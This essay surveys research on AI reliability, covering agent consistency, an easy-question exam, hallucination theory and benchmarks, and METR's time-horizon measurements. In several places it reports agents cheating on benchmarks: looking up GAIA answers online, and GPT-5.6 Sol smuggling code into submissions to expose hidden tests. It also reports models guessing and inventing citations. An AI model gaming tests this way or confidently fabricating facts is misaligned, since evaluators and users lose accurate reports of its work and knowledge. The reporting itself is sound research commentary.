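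They had also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The answers were in a file that the agents could open, the benchmark's name appeared in file paths, and some agents looked up copies of the answers online. An agent that looks up an answer will probably get it right every time, so the leaks could have raised both accuracy and consistency. After the researchers closed the leaks, fixed the formula and added the newer models, reliability still lagged behind accuracy.

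That strengthens the finding, but it still rests on only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. On τ-bench, a single task makes up almost 4% of the total. The researchers chose their measures before running the experiments, which reduces the risk that they picked the ones that best supported their view.

*New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, lists ways they could be wrong. One is that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, may not be improving slowly in absolute terms. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. An agent with a score of 0.85 would need to gain only 0.05 a year. The three researchers don't expect this because, like Karpathy, they think each further nine of reliability will be as hard to gain as the last.

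They also concede that the way an agent fails might stop mattering once it fails rarely enough. For unsupervised high-stakes work, they put that point at a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Nothing in their data comes close to 99.9%, but the newest model they tested came out in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and its successors.

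### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers at Google tested newer models on much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 544 prompts that people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

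The researchers began with the kind of mistakes that users post online when a new model comes out, sorted them by skill, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be simple, familiar to ordinary people and embarrassing for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam has 136 families of four closely related prompts, so a model can't do well just by getting lucky on one version of a question.

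The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and each could solve every family at least some of the time. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated answers and variants, they averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on an estimated 92.4% of families and sometimes failed on the remaining ten or so.

Repetition alone can explain a drop of about this size. If a model gives four independent answers that are each 98% likely to be right, all four will be right only 92% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the models have a separate problem with consistency, but it does show how a small error rate can affect someone who asks many similar questions.

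The choice of model matters much more. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least consistent. The exam tested small, fast models as well as the leading ones, and a company that picks a cheaper model could get far less reliability than the headline scores suggest.

### Pictures cause most of the errors

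Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had listed counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space among the simple tasks that were difficult for leading systems. Humanity's First Exam shows that this weakness remained in November.

Giving models more time to reason helped much more with mathematics and other text problems than with pictures. This is probably because a model can recheck a calculation and find a mistake, but if it has misread a picture, further reasoning starts from the same misreading. Other kinds of training, or tools that enlarge parts of an image, could help models read pictures better, but letting them think for longer is unlikely to be enough.

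So a model's reliability depends on what it is used for. Someone who uses a leading model only to edit text won't encounter most of the errors in the exam, but someone who wants it to read meters from photographs or click the right button on a screen may encounter many.

### How fast are models improving on easy questions?

Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* said that leading models had made "significant progress" on the exam over the previous six months. It gives no figure, but the newest models' high scores support the claim.

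The way Google chose the questions may exaggerate this progress. It included only questions that at least one of five models available in the spring of 2026 had answered incorrectly. A new model that made as many mistakes overall, but on different questions, would do better than those five on an exam built from their mistakes. A fair test of the improvement would use easy questions that were not chosen because an earlier model got them wrong.

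The same choice makes the exam harder than everyday use. The exam leaves out most easy questions because all five models answered them correctly on every try. A model that gets 98% on the exam should therefore get more than 98% on ordinary easy questions, although the exam can't show how much more. Other mistakes might be more common in ordinary use, since the exam doesn't cover long conversations and has few questions about obscure facts, where models often guess.

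### Can the two studies be compared?

The studies give different impressions partly because they define reliability differently. If a model goes from always failing a task to always solving it, Google's measure rises from 0% to 100%, while Princeton's outcome consistency stays at 1. Google's measure therefore rises almost automatically as models become more accurate. Princeton designed its score to avoid that, so the score can stay flat while an agent becomes far more useful.

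They also tested different models on different kinds of work.

| | Princeton study | Humanity's First Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Web research and customer service, with tools and many steps | One easy question at a time, in text or pictures |
| Newest model named | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
| Main measure | Consistency, robustness and predictability, kept apart from accuracy | Right every time, across repeats and variants |
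| Evidence about change | 24 months of releases | One exam, plus Google's statement about six months |

The best GAIA agent's 74% for two successes in a row and GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% both measure repeated success, but an agent on GAIA has many more chances to go wrong during each task. Small errors can add up over a long task even when a model almost always gets each step right. The difference between the two sets of scores therefore doesn't measure how much models improved between May and November.

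The results are compatible, because a model can become very good at single questions while an agent built on it still fails to detect that it is about to make a mistake, or changes its answer when a user rewords a request. The exam gives some reason to expect that agents built on GPT-6.2 Astra repeat their successes more often than those built on GPT-5.5, but it doesn't test whether they are better at asking for help when they need it.

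## Can language models stop making things up?

Most language models could make things up far less often than they do, because they can decline to answer. In autumn 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only about 5% of a large set of hard factual questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got more of the questions right, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers, because it usually guessed when it didn't know the answer. How much a model guesses seems to depend largely on how its developers train and test it.

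### Why imitation produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, none of them in the autumn, when Kalai was born.

They call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination and trace it to pre-training, which teaches a model to imitate text. They show that errors would appear even if all the training text were true.

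Their proof compares producing true statements with telling true statements from false ones. Producing them is at least as hard, because a model that writes statements can also be used to sort them. The model gives a probability to every statement it could produce, so a tester can accept the likely ones as true and reject the rest as false. If this method sorts badly, the model must also produce false statements.

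Suppose there are *V* true statements and *E* plausible false ones. Half of the test consists of true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half of false ones, drawn evenly from all *E*. The tester accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and can go wrong in two ways:

- The tester accepts a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/*E* of the false half of the test, but more than 1/*E* of what the model produces. The share of false statements that the tester accepts is therefore no larger than their share of the model's output.
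- The tester rejects a true statement because the model produces it too rarely. If the model produces statements below the threshold as often as the training text does, and the true ones among them fill at most *V*/*E* of its output, the rest must be false.

Adding the two gives a lower limit on the model's errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test sorted wrongly) − *V*/*E* − δ

The 2 is there because half of the test statements are true and half are false. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model and the training text produce the statements that the tester accepts.

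Suppose, for example, that a person's birthday does not appear in the model's training data. The model has no reason to favor any date, so it gives each one a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold, which is 1/364 because there are 364 false dates. The tester therefore rejects every date and gets the true half of the test wrong. The formula then puts the error rate at 1 − 1/364 or more, which is 99.7%. A date picked at random is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

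A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would imitate the training text badly, so δ would be large. Pre-training keeps δ small, because a model that produces some group of statements too often or too rarely can improve its predictions by correcting the proportion. Post-training can make δ larger. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct after pre-training, but less closely after reinforcement learning. The limit therefore applies to a model fresh from pre-training but may not apply to a finished chatbot.

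### Facts that appear only once

Counting the facts that appear exactly once in a model's training text gives an estimate of how many are missing from it, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the mentions of birthdays in the text are of birthdays mentioned only once, then about 20% of further mentions would be of birthdays that the text doesn't contain. A model that imitates the text will still state birthdays in those cases, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

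The calculation is almost the same as in Hutter's model of the long tail. A fact with frequency *f* appears exactly once in *n* examples with probability *nf*(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected share of one-off facts among the examples is the sum of *f*(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all facts. This sum is also the failure rate of Hutter's learner after *n* − 1 examples. One-off facts matter because a text with many of them is probably missing many others, even though a language model may remember the one-off facts themselves.

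Kalai and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability, the error rate on arbitrary facts like these is at least the share of one-offs minus the sum of 2/364 (for birthdays), (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* (for *N* training examples) and δ. With a billion examples, 20% one-offs and a δ of zero, the minimum error rate is about 19%. With only a million examples it is under 8%, so the bound is much weaker for small collections of facts.

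An earlier version of the result, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out users' questions and the option of saying "I don't know". Its definition of truth was also odd. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in that framework is anything the source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

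Other errors have a different cause and are easier to fix. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten tries. The model reads text in chunks such as "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Reasoning can fix a mistake like this, but it can't supply a stranger's birthday, so the model has to look the date up or decline to answer.

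### Why tests encourage guessing

Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know" when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that included something made up.

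Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. To make answering worthwhile only when the model is more than *t* confident, the test must deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance *c* of being right then has an expected score of *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and both know the answers to 60. One declines to answer the remaining 40. The other guesses and gets 8 of them right.

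| Confidence needed | Cost of a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −28 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −220 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% confidence threshold, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise the expected score whenever confidence is above 67%.

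A business can set the penalty for a wrong answer from its own costs, just as it can work out when to stop checking outputs. If a wrong answer costs 200 times what a right one saves, the model should answer only when it is at least 99.5% confident.

Kalai and colleagues want each test's instructions to state the threshold, so that a single model can adjust to each test. If the penalty isn't stated, models that guess less will do better on strict tests and models that guess more will do better on lenient ones, and developers will argue about which tests are fair. They also want the rule added to the tests developers already compete on, because one more hallucination test would achieve little if guessing still raised the score on all the others.

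The testing firm Artificial Analysis has taken a step in this direction. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's main index gives 10% of its weight to answering factual questions correctly and 5% to not guessing at the rest. For a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and never guesses, a guess would raise the expected score only if it were more than about 56% likely to be right.

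The explanation from test scores is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train two copies of a model under different scoring rules to see which guessed more. The remedy also depends on the model's confidence matching its accuracy. If right answers earned 1 point and wrong answers lost 3, a model that gave 100 answers with high confidence but got only 60 right would score −60, even if the instructions stated the confidence threshold clearly.

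### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that nobody can eliminate hallucination. In their formal setting, every question has exactly one correct answer, which some computer program could work out. They count a model as hallucinating if it gets at least one question wrong no matter how long it is trained.

They use a diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models down the side of a table and all the questions along the top. Then they choose the correct answer to the first question so that the first model gets it wrong, the answer to the second so that the second model does, and so on.

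| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Correct answer | No | Yes | No |

Every model in the list now makes at least one mistake. The list includes each model at every stage of its training, so further training doesn't help. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of every model up to the same position in the list. The tenth model then gets the tenth question and every later one wrong.

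Xu and colleagues conclude that language models will inevitably hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers. The mathematics is sound, and it shows that every computer program, including the one in a pocket calculator, has some set of well-defined questions it can't answer perfectly.

But the proof doesn't estimate how often a model will be wrong on questions people actually ask. It defines the correct answers so that they differ from the models' answers, whereas the capital of France doesn't depend on a model's output. Even infinitely many errors can be very rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only ten of them among the first billion whole numbers.

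Xu and colleagues' proof also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it differs from the one correct answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums and otherwise says "I don't know". It never makes anything up, yet by Xu and colleagues' definition it hallucinates about almost everything. The two papers define hallucination differently, so their results don't conflict. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its title.

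Such a program would be of little use as a general assistant. A useful model has to answer many questions and still recognize the ones it would get wrong, and only experiments can show how well models do that.

### Real sources with invented details

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 in conversations about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Except in programming, the tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge fetched the sources, including full PDFs, and checked whether each one existed and supported the claim. For programming, it checked whether the code used software packages or functions that don't exist.

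Even the best models hallucinated often. Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Web search cut these rates to 30.2% and 38.2%, but Opus 4.5 made slightly more errors in programming with search than without.

On the research questions, search nearly solved one problem and left much of the other:

| Share of claims | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, with search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, with search |
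|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source was wrong or didn't exist | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| The source didn't support the claim | 73.8% | 51.6% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

A reader can check that a paper exists with a quick search, but has to open it to check that it contains the finding attributed to it. Fan and colleagues suggest that models are more accurate about titles than details because titles appear all over the web, while the details usually appear only in the full text. The models also couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so better tools might remove some of these errors.

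Mistakes also carried over from one answer to the next, because the model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared later. In programming, however, the error rate fell as the conversation went on, because users' requests became narrower.

These rates are much higher than most users would see, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects and counted a true statement as a hallucination if the model cited the wrong source for it. The judge can also be wrong. It agreed with human checkers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two human checkers agreed with each other on 92.5%. That comparison covered only about 120 claims.

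In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented paintings and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline the questions about invented works and to guess about the obscure ones. The training text may contain a few traces of a real but little-known painting, enough to give a guess some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues would expect a model trained on ordinary tests to guess in this situation.

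### How often do models guess?

Artificial Analysis built a test of how models behave when they don't know something. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models can't search the web, and they are told that declining to answer is better than giving a wrong answer. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per ton. "25" counts as partially correct, and "28.0" as incorrect.

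Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + declined)

The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it doesn't show what share of a model's answers are wrong. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 10 wrong has a rate of 100%. One that gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong, and declines to answer 60 has a rate of 25%, although it made twice as many errors. Some wrong answers may not be guesses, since a model can learn something false from its training text.

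The firm also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, so giving an answer raises the expected score if it is more than 50% likely to be correct.

The current version of Artificial Analysis' test has 3,000 questions, after the firm removed some that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon on this version. In November the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

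Some reports confuse the two Gemini models. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes the lower figure to Carbon, citing an update of 7 November. That figure is probably Argon's, which rounds to 4%. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon led on net score, with 54.

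Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, even higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Per 100 questions, Fable gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Someone who couldn't check the answers should prefer Fable only if a right answer does more than about twice as much good as a wrong one does harm.

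When Carbon answered a question instead of declining it, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable. Carbon couldn't have done this by declining questions at random, so it must have been able to tell, to a useful degree, which facts it was likely to get wrong. The agents in the Princeton study were poor at predicting their failures, but they were older models and had to judge whole tasks with many steps. It may be easier for a model to recognize that it doesn't know a fact than to predict that it will make a mistake halfway through a customer's booking.

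### Does guessing fall as models improve?

OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, guessed more than o1 had, even though developers were counting on reasoning to improve models. Reinforcement learning may have contributed, since Song and colleagues (cited by Fan and colleagues) warn that it can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. GPT-5, released four months later, made far fewer factual errors than o3.

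Results on AA-Omniscience since then show that how much a model knows and how often it guesses can change independently. The last column is the share of all questions that the model answered incorrectly, calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
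| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% |

The first two rows come from Jackson and colleagues. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than the previous leader's. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The last two models' scores are from the newer, harder version of the test.

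More capable models know more, so they make fewer factual errors even if they guess just as readily. GPT-5.5, for example, had a slightly higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers. In HalluHard, the average hallucination rate without search also fell with ability, from 85.1% for the smallest GPT-5 model to 75.9% for the middle one and 71.8% for the standard one.

Models' tendency to guess has changed much more abruptly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of correct answers rose by 4 percentage points. Two months later, the rate was higher for GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59%,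 though the new questions may partly explain the increase.

A low rate doesn't require much ability, either. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the older questions, at 1%. A model that small can't answer many questions correctly across 42 specialist subjects, so it must have declined to answer most of them. Haiku gave less than a quarter as many correct answers as Fable, but about the same share of wrong ones.

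Reasoning has no consistent effect on how often models guess. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 declined more often when it reasoned first, while DeepSeek's model declined less often. On legal questions, more reasoning effort made little difference to Opus 4.5.

These differences suggest that training is the main influence on how much a model guesses. Developers don't publish enough detail to show which change in training made the difference, and a model also needs some ability to recognize what it doesn't know. But a difference in general ability wouldn't explain why a model as strong as Fable guesses six times as readily as Carbon. Developers can probably reduce made-up answers without waiting for a more capable model, though they would also lose some correct guesses.

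Even Carbon was wrong in about one of every 14 answers it gave, which is a little over one nine of reliability. Only experts could be expected to answer these questions from memory, and Carbon should do better on easier ones. Its greater advantage is that it declined or only partly answered more than a third of the questions, so a user could look those up instead of checking everything.

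## How do small errors add up in long tasks?

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. A difference that barely shows on single questions can therefore decide whether an agent finishes a long task. Real agents do better than this because they fix many of their own mistakes. Even so, the tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time are only a tenth to a quarter as long as those they complete 50% of the time.

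### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic in talks in 2023 to argue against building AI on language models. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer.

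| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The formula assumes that each step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before it, and that nobody repairs mistakes.

An agent is much more likely to finish a long task if it can fix its own mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake at 1 step in 100 but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them. Only 1 step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without any rises from 37% to 90%. Outside checks, such as software tests or votes among several copies of a model, can have the same effect. But noticing a mistake isn't enough when the step can't be undone, such as wiring money to a stranger.

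LeCun's formula is hard to reconcile with how reasoning models perform. If a model writes 10,000 tokens before answering and gets 90% of its answers right, the formula implies that only about one token in 95,000 leads it to a wrong answer. It also implies that longer reasoning should make answers worse, but models usually do better on hard mathematics when they reason for longer. The model can recover from most errors in a chain of thought by rechecking a step and starting again from there.

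Errors may also be concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose an agent fails on an average of 1% of steps, but the rate is 0.1% in half of its tasks and 1.9% in the other half. If each task takes 100 steps, the agent will finish about 90% of the easier tasks and 15% of the harder ones, or 53% overall. It would finish about 37% if every task had the same 1% rate.

### Small gains and repeated mistakes

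The same formula shows how test scores can understate progress. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) points out that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a test score, but it raises the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing from 69 to 693. If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy believes, steady work makes the length of those tasks grow exponentially.

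Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn a model received more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

Larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the model's own mistakes stayed in its record of earlier turns. When researchers put wrong answers into that record, the model made more mistakes in later turns. This makes sense for a system that learned to continue text, since another error is the most natural continuation of a record full of errors.

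Letting models reason before each answer largely removed this effect, but making them bigger did not. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

Mistakes can therefore make later mistakes more likely, an effect the simple formula leaves out. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for a programming agent, because the agent often gets an error message when something goes wrong, while the models in the experiment had no such signal.

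### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures how long a task an agent can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Since January 2026, METR has used 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.

The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

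METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are new to each project, so they need longer than an experienced employee who already knows the code. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the agent can replace two hours of that employee's work.

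When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported from METR's evaluation that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. METR later raised the 50% figure to 3 hours 34 minutes, using its larger set of tasks.

An agent with a 50% success rate may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, it would complete a randomly chosen task twice in a row about 42% of the time, compared with 25% if it had an even chance on every task.

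### The latest horizons

According to METR, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, faster than the average of about every 196 days since 2019. In the original data, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same pace as the 50% horizon, which doubled every 207.

By spring 2026, METR's measurements were reaching their limit. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives 17.4 hours at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours, and about 3.1 hours at 80% success.

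OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it often cheated. In one task it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

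METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. An employer should care most about the top row, because an agent that fakes a result hasn't done the job.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Relying on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of those tasks doubles every 3.6 months.

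### What the tasks leave out

The older results for long tasks rest on little evidence. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Metavert reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or longer. For these reasons, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, although she works at METR. She still thought the figure showed that her forecasts from less than two months earlier were too low.

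Cheating may also inflate the results for long tasks. In a review that METR published in May 2026, at least 16% of the successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, according to Metavert.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, have clear goals, and are scored automatically. An employee more often has to find out what a client wants, or work with code that only a colleague understands. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

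OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of between two and three hours, far below a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do on real research tasks. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart's trend would imply. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give their agents, so the company's figures don't measure the same thing as METR's, but they are closer to what an employer would want to know.

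### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple rule for how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, which is equally likely to decay in the next minute however long it has already lasted.

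Ord's rule is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. It holds if a task consists of many subtasks, each with an independent chance of failure, and the agent must succeed at all of them. The total risk doesn't depend on how the task is divided, so one 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks combined.

The rule also explains how an agent can manage an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, even when the longer task is just two days of similar work. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

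For an agent with a half-life of 16 hours, the model gives these limits:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | About 5 hours |
| 90% | About 2½ hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes |

An agent that succeeds at half of its two-day tasks could therefore handle only tasks of about a minute if its user needed it to succeed 99.9% of the time.

### Do real agents have half-lives?

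Ord compared his curve with METR's results for six agents and thought it fit them about as well as METR's own curve, even though his has one adjustable number instead of two. He stressed that this was only suggestive. His model predicts that an 80% horizon is about a third as long as a 50% one, but measured 80% horizons have been shorter than that.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | Measured 80% horizon (95% interval) |
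|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes (96–402) |

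The GPT-5 row uses the launch figures, and the other rows use figures from Metavert. Four of the six intervals include the prediction, so no single model is strong evidence against Ord. But all seven measured horizons are shorter than predicted. The measurements use largely the same tasks, so a fault in those tasks could affect them all.

Inaccurate human times are one such fault. If METR lists a task as taking 30 minutes when it really takes five hours, agents will often fail it, which makes them look unreliable at short tasks. METR (2026) expects these errors to make the 80% horizons too short and the 50% horizons of the best models too long. Correcting the times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

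Some tasks are also harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5 instead of 3.1, even though its failure rate is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

Ord has since dropped the idea of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on (quoted in Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026). This would make sense if most failures came from misunderstanding the task at the start. But Zhao proves that METR's curve can't establish that the risk falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve whether the risk within each task falls, stays constant or rises.

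### Running the same task twice

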